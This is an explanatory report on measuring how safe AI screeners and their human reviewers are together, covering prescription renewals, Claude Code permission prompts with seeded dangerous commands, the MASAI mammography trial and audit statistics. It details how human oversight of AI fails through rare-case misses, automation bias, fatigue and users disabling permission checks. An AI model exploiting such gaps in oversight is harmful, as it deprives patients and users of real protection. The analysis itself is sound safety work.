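In tests on real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system gave a verdict on 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. Simply trusting GPT-4's stated probabilities met the target in 0.1% of trials. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, but it also held in more than 90% of trials when the new answers came from different chatbots.

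An operator could use the same method for a screener, with physicians supplying the verdicts. This would guarantee a level of agreement with the physicians, but the screener could still miss any number of harmful cases. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 97% of requests. If the operator sets a target of 95% agreement and samples 500 cases, a screener that approves everything would differ from the reviewers' verdicts on about 15. The upper limit on its disagreement rate would be about 4.2%, below the 5% allowed, so under the method it would decide every case without deferring any. It would meet the guarantee and miss all the harmful cases.

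The method also tends to defer cases that people disagree about, which suits predicting preferences but not screening for safety. Jung and colleagues found that people disagreed with one another more on the pairs the system left undecided than on the pairs it judged. If every physician would overlook a drug interaction, they wouldn't disagree about it, so a screener trained to predict their verdicts would probably pass it with high confidence.

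An operator could use the same mathematics to limit the miss rate, measured against a stricter reference standard than the reviewers' verdicts. To show with 90% confidence that a screener misses fewer than 10% of harmful cases, the operator would need a sample with at least 22 harmful cases, all of them caught. If 3% of requests are harmful, finding 22 would mean checking more than 700 requests against the stricter standard.

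## Are cases safe once they are handed to a person?

A screener's miss rate counts every deferred case as caught. This is correct only if the person who receives the case notices what is wrong with it.

### The combined miss rate

A harmful case goes ahead if the screener passes it, or if the screener defers it and the reviewer then lets it through:

combined miss rate = share passed + (share deferred × reviewer's miss rate)

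Both shares are shares of the harmful cases. Suppose a screener passes 10% of them and defers the other 90%.

| Reviewer catches | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100% of deferred harmful cases | 10% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 13.6% | 88% |

If the screener never blocks cases itself, a harmful case is stopped only when the screener defers it and the reviewer then catches it, so the two rates multiply. If the screener defers 90% of harmful cases and the reviewer catches 90% of those, together they stop 81%. The reviewer alone would stop 90% by reading every case, as would the screener if it blocked the cases it defers. Two such reviewers who both read every case would stop 99%, if either could stop a case and their mistakes were unrelated.

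By the same formula, the reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful cases would still miss 86% of them if the screener deferred every one. Lowering that figure would require better review.

The reviewer's miss rate has to be measured on deferred cases, because these can be easier or harder to judge than harmful cases in general. A newer prescription with a different dose is easy to spot, especially if the screener gives that as its reason for deferring. A misleading reason could make the problem harder to spot. If the screener defers a metformin request because the patient mentioned hay fever, the physician may deal with the hay fever and overlook the patient's kidney problem.

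Utah's results can't show how high the physicians' own miss rate is. Miss rates are calculated from those results by assuming the physicians' verdicts are correct, which makes the physicians' miss rate zero by definition.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The 13.6% figure comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made its classifier the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They worked with the coding agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

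The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

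If the classifier had deferred the 937 commands to these testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had behaved the same way, they would have stopped 137. The combined miss rate would have been 87%, compared with 11% when the classifier blocks.

Having the testers check the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little. They rejected 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. Commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognize too.

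Testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Testers who clicked quickly may have seen more prompts, which could explain some of the drop.

With 1,053 testers, chance can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the setting may not resemble real work. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone about to lose a week of their own work might read more carefully. The testers also knew they were in a study, which could have made them more alert or more confident that nothing could go wrong. The dangerous commands were obvious, and both the people and the classifier might have caught fewer subtle ones. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to promote its product.

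The prompts were also routine and gave no warning. A person might look much more carefully at each command if the screener deferred only a few and gave a reason for each. Since the comparison covered only dangerous commands, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were working on their own projects and which its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

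### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August figures. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is dangerous. The contrast between 39% and 3% is therefore only suggestive, whereas the experiment measured detection directly.

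Many users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If prompts appear too often, users may turn them off, and then nobody reviews the commands.

### Why people miss rare cases

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

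Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts in their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the regular caseload of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

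| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So most of the cancers missed in the clinic were ones a reader could see.

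The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Only one radiologist read each scan in the clinic, and a false alarm in the laboratory had no consequences for a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on it. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

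Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see, which can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as likely on a scan with cancer as on one without. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the shadow has a 95% chance of cancer. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 17%. A reader who reports only likely cancers would dismiss the shadow in the second case, even though a 17% chance of cancer is well worth investigating. People also tend to stop searching sooner when they don't expect to find anything.

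The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. But in their own experiments, students searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of the displays, and adding displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, improved detection in the ordinary displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When the students had to look for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Practice at spotting drug interactions might therefore do little to help a physician notice a missing kidney test.

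### Automation bias and tiredness

Reviewers can also rely too much on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggestion. They gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20–46% of the time when it was wrong.

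This automation bias is mainly a risk when physicians check renewals that the AI has recommended. It could also affect deferrals that came with a message such as "probably safe, please confirm", because such a message is in effect a recommendation.

Long sessions also tire reviewers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. That drop means more false alarms rather than more misses, so tiredness doesn't always make people more lenient. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. A single case can't establish that the workload caused the error.

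### How more deferrals can lower detection

When a screener starts deferring more cases, the added cases are usually less risky than those it already deferred. Harmful cases then make up a smaller share of the reviewer's longer queue, and the reviewer may begin to miss some that they would previously have caught.

The table again uses the invented screener that receives 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and passes 10 of the harmful ones at a deferral rate of 28%. The reviewer's miss rates are estimates between two laboratory results, 16% at a prevalence of 10% and 30% at a prevalence of 1%.

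| Deferral rate | Share of deferrals that are harmful | Reviewer's miss rate | Harmful cases passed | Missed by the reviewer | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 19% | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 28% | 3.2% | 23% | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 50% | 1.9% | 26% | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 29% | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Raising the deferral rate from 10% to 28% prevents about 16 misses. Above 28%, the screener passes fewer harmful cases but the reviewer misses more, so the total hardly changes. Deferring everything would take 7,200 more reviews than deferring 28% and would prevent about one more miss. Fatigue could make the reviewer miss even more cases at the higher rates.

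Reviewing medical requests is different from searching pictures for a target, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Extra deferrals help only if the reviewer catches more harmful cases among the new deferrals than they start to miss among the cases the screener was already deferring. A reviewer whose accuracy never changes always meets this condition.

This also affects how much over-caution is right. With an over-caution rate of 90%, reviewers find nothing wrong in nine out of ten of the cases they see. If this makes them less attentive, the best cut-off is higher than Chow's rule suggests.

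Utah's physicians judged 69% of escalations appropriate, so cases that need their attention are not rare among those escalated to them. Rarity is a greater concern when they check recommended renewals. They questioned only 9% of those, and dangerous ones are presumably rarer.

### Learning to defer

An operator can account for the reviewer's weaknesses when building the screener. In an approach called learning to defer, developers train a model on cases with known answers and the reviewer's decisions on those cases. The model learns to make predictions and to estimate when the reviewer would do better. According to Mou and colleagues, Madras and colleagues first formulated the approach in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first training method proven to lead to the best rule.

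The training tries to minimize the errors of the model and the reviewer together:

expected errors = E[(1 − r) × 1(model is wrong) + r × 1(reviewer is wrong)]

Here r is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't, and each 1(…) counts one error when the statement in brackets is true. The best policy is to defer when:

P(reviewer is right | case) ≥ P(model is right | case)

Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 80%. It should defer if reviewers get such cases right 90% of the time, and keep the case if they get only 70% right. The decision therefore depends on how accurate reviewers are on that kind of case, as well as on the model's confidence.

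This version treats all errors as equally bad and reviews as free. A safety screener also has to weigh the costs, as in the earlier example where a review cost $10 and a miss $1,000. If a case has a 5% risk and the reviewer would catch the problem only a tenth of the time, the $10 review prevents an expected $5 of harm, so it isn't worth doing. But passing the case has an expected loss of $50, so the screener should block it or send it to somebody with better information.

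Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research introduced CoDoC, a well-known medical system of this kind. It works with an existing AI that gives each scan a confidence score. CoDoC learns from past cases with known diagnoses at which scores clinicians are more accurate than the AI, and it defers scans with those scores to clinicians. On data from a UK breast screening program, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with a third to settle disagreements, at the same false negative rate.

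The researchers tested CoDoC using decisions that clinicians had already made. In real use, clinicians would see only the deferred scans. The cancer rate among these scans would differ from that in their usual work, and they might know that the scans were difficult for the AI. This could change their accuracy, and therefore the scores at which CoDoC should defer.

Later systems still divide cases by who is better at them. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes such a system for judging liver damage from scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, which is severe scarring, and the model was better at detecting early scarring. Dividing the cases this way reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74–92%.

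#### Reviewers who change during the day

Most methods for learning to defer assume that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. Zhang and colleagues trained a system that tracks how many cases it has already deferred. In their simulations, the reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls. In one example, it starts at 90%, reaches 100% and declines towards 70%. Each deferral brings the decline closer, so the system has to balance the benefit of deferring a case now against the reviewer's lower accuracy on later ones. On four image datasets, the system was more accurate than earlier methods at every deferral rate compared.

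Mou and colleagues let the system learn a reviewer's performance pattern from the order of the cases and whether the reviewer's most recent checked answer was right. They tested it on three simulated reviewers based on real people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy was higher than with a system that ignored time, rising from 90.4% to 93.7% for the reviewer whose performance changed most and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest gain. Replaying the people's actual answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest could have been due to chance.

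They also simulated a radiologist over a working week, exaggerating the decline in accuracy to tell the methods apart. The new system did better again, but neither group has tested its method with working clinicians. Both simulations assume that a reviewer's accuracy depends on time or workload, not on the difficulty of the case.

These methods make a deferral rate harder to interpret. When the system estimates that the reviewer is tired, it keeps more cases for itself. An operator could see the deferral rate fall and conclude that the screener had become more capable, when the reviewers had become less reliable. Mou and colleagues warn that keeping more cases also reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model itself is wrong. A system that has nearly stopped deferring also gets too little feedback to detect when the reviewer recovers.

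Training any of these systems also requires correct answers from a source other than the reviewer. Otherwise, the system would learn that the reviewer is never wrong.

### The MASAI trial

Randomizing cases and following what happens tests more directly whether a screener and its reviewers are safe together. In Sweden's national breast screening program, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every scan (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

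In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Readers were to look at the scan without these marks first and then turn them on. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so the results are unlikely to be due to one group having better readers.

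The radiologists could see the risk scores, in a deliberate attempt to use the prevalence effect. A high score meant that cancer was more likely, so seeing one should make them less likely to miss a cancer. A low score should make them less likely to recall a healthy woman for further tests.

The radiologists did not simply follow the AI. It flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and they were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39%. This part of the AI's work looks poor if it is judged by agreement.

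The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

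| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. One minus sensitivity therefore measures the share of cancers that the AI and the radiologists together missed. This miss rate was 19.5% with AI support and 26.2% without it, even though radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

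The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. An expert panel noted this in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* but still took the results as confirming a role for AI-supported reading.

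The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later in that group. Since randomization should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably not have been discovered within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers found early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them raises measured sensitivity without benefiting anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the largest increase in invasive cancers was in the lowest grade.

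Interval cancers are a better test of misses because finding harmless cancers can't lower their number. They include cancers that were already on the scan and cancers that grew afterwards. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers found at screening and 45% of the interval cancers. So the AI rated as high risk many scans that had led to no diagnosis at the time. But more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader under the MASAI rules.

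### Why MASAI is stronger evidence than agreement

The MASAI trial used biopsies and cancer registries, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists overlooked still counted as a miss if it appeared within two years. An agreement rate between the AI and the radiologists would have treated the radiologists' opinion as the truth. The researchers also followed the women whose scans had raised no suspicion, who correspond to the passed cases that an operator normally never checks. The control group showed how many cancers ordinary practice missed.

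A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it doesn't show that a screener can safely pass cases alone. It is closer to the first phases of Utah's pilot than to the last, in which physicians see only 5–10% of renewals. The trial also tested the routing, the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It used one AI product and one make of scanner in a country that recalls few women, so it can't show whether the results would be the same elsewhere.

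Utah could randomize requests between the AI and ordinary renewals and compare patient outcomes, but the trial would have to be large. MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. If serious harm from renewals were as rare as interval cancers were in MASAI's control group, we would expect about four cases among the 2,317 requests that Doctronic received from January through September.

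## How can harmful cases that the screener passed be found and counted?

Few operators could run a trial as large as MASAI, but most can pay someone to check some of the cases their screener passed. A few hundred checks can show that a screener misses far more than its deferrals suggest, but it takes many more to show that it misses almost nothing.

### Correcting for unchecked cases

Suppose a screener receives 10,000 requests, defers 2,000 and passes the other 8,000. Reviewers decide all the deferred requests and also check 400 of the passed ones, chosen at random. For now, we assume their verdicts are always right.

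| | Deferred | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Checked cases | 2,000 | 400 |
| Harmful cases among those checked | 150 | 5 |
| Weight of each checked case | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated harmful cases | 150 | 100 |

If the operator simply pools the checked cases, it counts 5 misses among 155 harmful cases, a miss rate of 3%. The pool contains too few misses because reviewers checked only one pass in 20, which is the verification bias described earlier.

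To correct it, the operator weights each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A checked pass had a 5% chance, so it stands for 20 passes, and the 5 misses stand for 100. The estimated miss rate is 100 out of 250, or 40%. With the same weights, the estimated false alarm rate falls from 82% to 19%.

Begg and Greenes derived an equivalent correction from Bayes' theorem in 1983. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, set out both versions for medical tests. For a screener that never blocks, the Begg and Greenes formula becomes:

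miss rate = (P × hP) / (P × hP + D × hD)

If a screener passes 80% of cases and defers 20%, and checks find that 1.25% of the passed cases and 7.5% of the deferred cases are harmful, then the estimated share of harmful cases that the screener passed is (0.8 × 1.25%) / (0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 7.5%), or 40%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 61%, but even the low end is more than five times the uncorrected figure.

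The correction assumes that the checked passes are typical of the unchecked ones. They might not be if reviewers checked only patients who had volunteered their medical records, since those patients could be healthier or better organized. If the chance of a check depends on something the operator has recorded, such as the type of drug, the operator can make the correction separately for each type. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this more general method for breast cancer tests where imaging and clinical findings influence who gets a definitive diagnosis.

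No formula helps if reviewers never check a certain kind of pass, because the weight for those cases would be one divided by a zero chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections need every case to have some chance of inclusion, which is rarely realistic when human decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

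Corrections can also be inaccurate when harmful cases are scarce. Arifin and Yusof simulated a test that detects 90% of ill patients, in groups of 200 people of whom about 20 were ill. The Begg and Greenes correction underestimated the detection rate, at about 84% on average. With 1,000 people the error almost disappeared. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), they tested two more elaborate methods, which did about as well as the established ones. An operator would therefore probably gain more from extra checks than from a more complex correction.

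### Selective labels

Verification bias is closely related to what machine learning researchers call the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of predicting whether defendants will fail to appear in court if released before trial. Researchers can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. If the judge noticed something that the data don't include, released and detained defendants with identical records may pose different risks.

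*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows what researchers can learn about an algorithm's performance when outcomes are visible for only some cases. If the decision-maker had information that wasn't recorded, the data may only narrow that performance to a range. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that the recorded information explains which outcomes are visible, and that every kind of case has some visible outcomes.

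When a prescription screener defers a renewal and a physician stops it, nobody learns whether the drug would have hurt the patient. A renewal that the screener passes gets no physician's verdict, but an injury may come to light later. Combining physicians' verdicts with reported injuries can be very misleading. In the example above, suppose 5 of the 100 misses lead to reported injuries. Comparing those 5 injuries with the 150 deferrals that reviewers judged harmful gives a miss rate of 3% again, although the true rate is 40%.

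Selective labels can also mislead a model during training. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. The models predicted which patients would then get a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients they did fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, the AUROCs for predicting a major heart problem within 30 days were only 0.38 to 0.48, so the models tended to rate patients who stayed well as riskier than those who had a major heart problem.

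This happens because doctors rarely order an invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG unless something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries them. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model given only the ECG can learn to associate a normal one with illness. The outcome to be predicted was also different in the untested group, which could explain some of the drop. But models trained only on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 in that group.

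A screener trained only on reviewers' verdicts about deferrals could learn a misleading pattern. Suppose patients with unremarkable files reach a physician only when they ask for one, usually because something is wrong. Unremarkable files would then be associated with high risk among the reviewed cases, but not among patients in general. Adding verdicts on a random sample of cases the screener passed would correct this.

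### Random audits of passes

Lawyers use random audits to check what their searches missed. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, and keyword searches or software discard most of the collection before anyone reads it. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant, and it corresponds to the harm rate among the cases a screener passes.

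*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) explains why such tests are needed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found 20% on average. Their results looked good to them because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. An operator could make the same mistake by treating a high share of appropriate deferrals, such as Utah's 69%, as a sign that the screener catches most harmful cases.

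In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required a drug company to check a random sample of the documents its search had excluded. The company had proposed to discuss further searches only if the other side had reason to believe that documents were missing, and it objected to the cost of sampling but offered no evidence of it. The court reasoned that any search misses something and that sampling is the way to find out how much. Waiting for complaints about a screener has the same drawback as the company's proposal, because people can't easily complain about errors they don't know about.

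A low elusion rate, like a low harm rate among passes, can occur alongside a high miss rate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) give an example of 500,000 documents, about 2% of them relevant. Reviewers find 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discarded documents. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but the miss rate is about 33% (95% confidence interval 17% to 59%).

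The main weakness of a random audit is that it finds few misses when misses are rare. In a patent dispute over portable fans, one company checked 2,397 discarded emails and found two relevant ones. Favro, the court's special master, estimated in his order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023) that about 530 relevant emails remained among the 662,502 discarded. With only two found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

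### Heavier audits of risky groups

The company in that dispute then searched its discards for emails that mentioned neck fans and either of two men. It found 28 documents, all relevant and none in the random sample. A random sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28, so their absence was to be expected, although Favro thought it raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test. The random sample was useful for estimating how many relevant documents remained, but the targeted search was a much better way to find some of them.

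An operator can check some groups of passes more heavily than others and weight the results to account for the difference. For example, if 800 of the 8,000 passes are for blood thinners, reviewers might check 200 of those and 200 of the other 7,200.

| | Blood thinners | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 800 | 7,200 |
| Checked passes | 200 | 200 |
| Misses among those checked | 6 | 1 |
| Weight | 4 | 36 |
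| Estimated misses | 24 | 36 |

The weighted estimate is 60 misses in all. Without the weights, the 7 misses found in 400 checks would give an estimate of 140. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 40 renewals of blood thinners, too few to learn much about the drugs for which a miss could do the most harm.

This method works best if the operator already knows where the risks are. More than half of the estimated misses come from a single case in the lightly checked group, and if reviewers hadn't picked it, the estimate would have been 24. The screener's confident errors are likely to be in that group too, because it contains the cases that neither the screener nor the operator flagged as risky. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample for most document reviews and suggest separate groups only when there are specific reasons to expect them to differ.

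### Seeded cases

An operator can create harmful cases and see whether the screener catches them, instead of searching for rare misses. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who spots something presses a button and immediately learns whether the software had added it.

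*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of the bags. To check whether the results predicted how well officers detect real threats, the study compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests. For an officer one standard deviation better than average on the projected images, the odds of finding a real item were 48% higher, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%.

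Scores on the projected images were therefore useful for telling good officers from poor ones, but less suitable for directly estimating how many real threats get through. The average detection rate for projected images rose over the four years to about 90%, compared with 79% in the covert tests. Officers may have improved, but they may also have come to recognize the images, since the airport had only about 1,000 in each of its two libraries and replaced as few as 10% a year. Buser and colleagues also cite a study in which officers thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

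As scores approached the maximum, it became harder to tell officers apart. In the first six months, about 93 tests per officer were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences rather than luck. In the last six months, 189 were needed. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

An operator could test a prescription screener in a similar way, by submitting requests from fictional patients. One patient might ask for a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy and mention in passing that she is trying to become pregnant. Because the operator knows every seeded case is harmful, a fairly small number gives a useful estimate of the miss rate. If the screener passes 10 of 100, the miss rate for such cases is probably between 5% and 18%. The operator would also have to make sure no pharmacy filled the prescriptions.

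Seeded cases cover only dangers somebody has thought of, which is their main weakness. If developers adjust the screener until it catches every seeded case, it may still miss new dangers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with their repaired checks. The results also don't show how many harmful cases are in the real stream, so an operator can't calculate the number of misses from them without an audit or some other estimate.

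### Follow-up of outcomes

Following patients after a renewal can reveal problems that neither the screener nor a reviewer could have seen in the file, but it can take a long time and produce unclear results. Suppose 100 of 8,000 passes are misses, and one in 20 of those misses sends the patient to hospital within three months. That adds five hospital visits. If 2% of patients would have gone to hospital anyway, there are another 160 visits. That number could easily vary by 25 through chance, so an operator who only counted visits would never notice the extra five.

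The operator could investigate each visit to see whether the renewed drug was involved, or compare the total with a large control group, as the MASAI researchers did. Neither approach would find the other 95 misses, because those patients were not obviously harmed. Schubert and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they used heart problems within 30 days as a stand-in for missed diagnoses. They acknowledge that many missed diagnoses don't lead to such problems, which can also have other causes.

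### The rule of three

An audit that finds no misses still leaves room for some. If a share p of passes is harmful, the chance that n independently chosen passes are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

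p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article that recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the harm rate | Misses this allows in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
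| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

In Utah, each medication group needs 250 prescriptions before it can leave phase one. Even if physicians found nothing wrong with any of them, up to 1.2% of renewals in that group could be harmful. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals with no problems found. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026, so reaching 30,000 at that pace would take more than 37 years.

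Suppose reviewers audit 10% of 10,000 passes, the share Fierce Healthcare reports for Utah's phase two, and find no misses. The bound is 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, so there could be about 30 misses among all 10,000 passes. If reviewers also found 90 harmful cases among the deferrals, the miss rate could be as high as 30 of 120 harmful cases, or 25%.

A 10% audit is also quite likely to find no misses when some exist. If there are 10, each has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 10 are left out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 5 misses, it is 59%.

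The bound depends on the number of cases audited, and very little on the percentage. In phase three, Utah's agreement requires physicians to review 5–10% of renewals each month. At the 2026 pace, that would be three to seven a month. Even at 10%, a year of clean audits would cover only about 80 renewals, and the bound would be nearly 4%.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose reviewers have checked 30 renewals of a new drug and found no misses, and 1,000 renewals of an older drug and found 10. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the new drug's miss rate, while the older drug's observed miss rate is 1%. An operator who treated the bound as an estimate would think the new drug was ten times as risky, when the main difference is that reviewers have checked fewer of its renewals.

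Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper bounds to be conservative can backfire in later calculations of this kind. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the new data with earlier knowledge. If earlier experience with similar drugs is worth 100 checks with one miss, the estimates become 1 / 130 for the new drug and 11 / 1,100 for the older one, or 0.8% and 1.0%. The drawback is that a company could choose an optimistic starting point. To prevent this, a regulator could agree on the starting point before the audit and also ask for the rule-of-three bound.

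### When the bounds fail

The rule of three assumes independent cases, an unchanged screener and reviewers who recognize every harmful case. A real audit is unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

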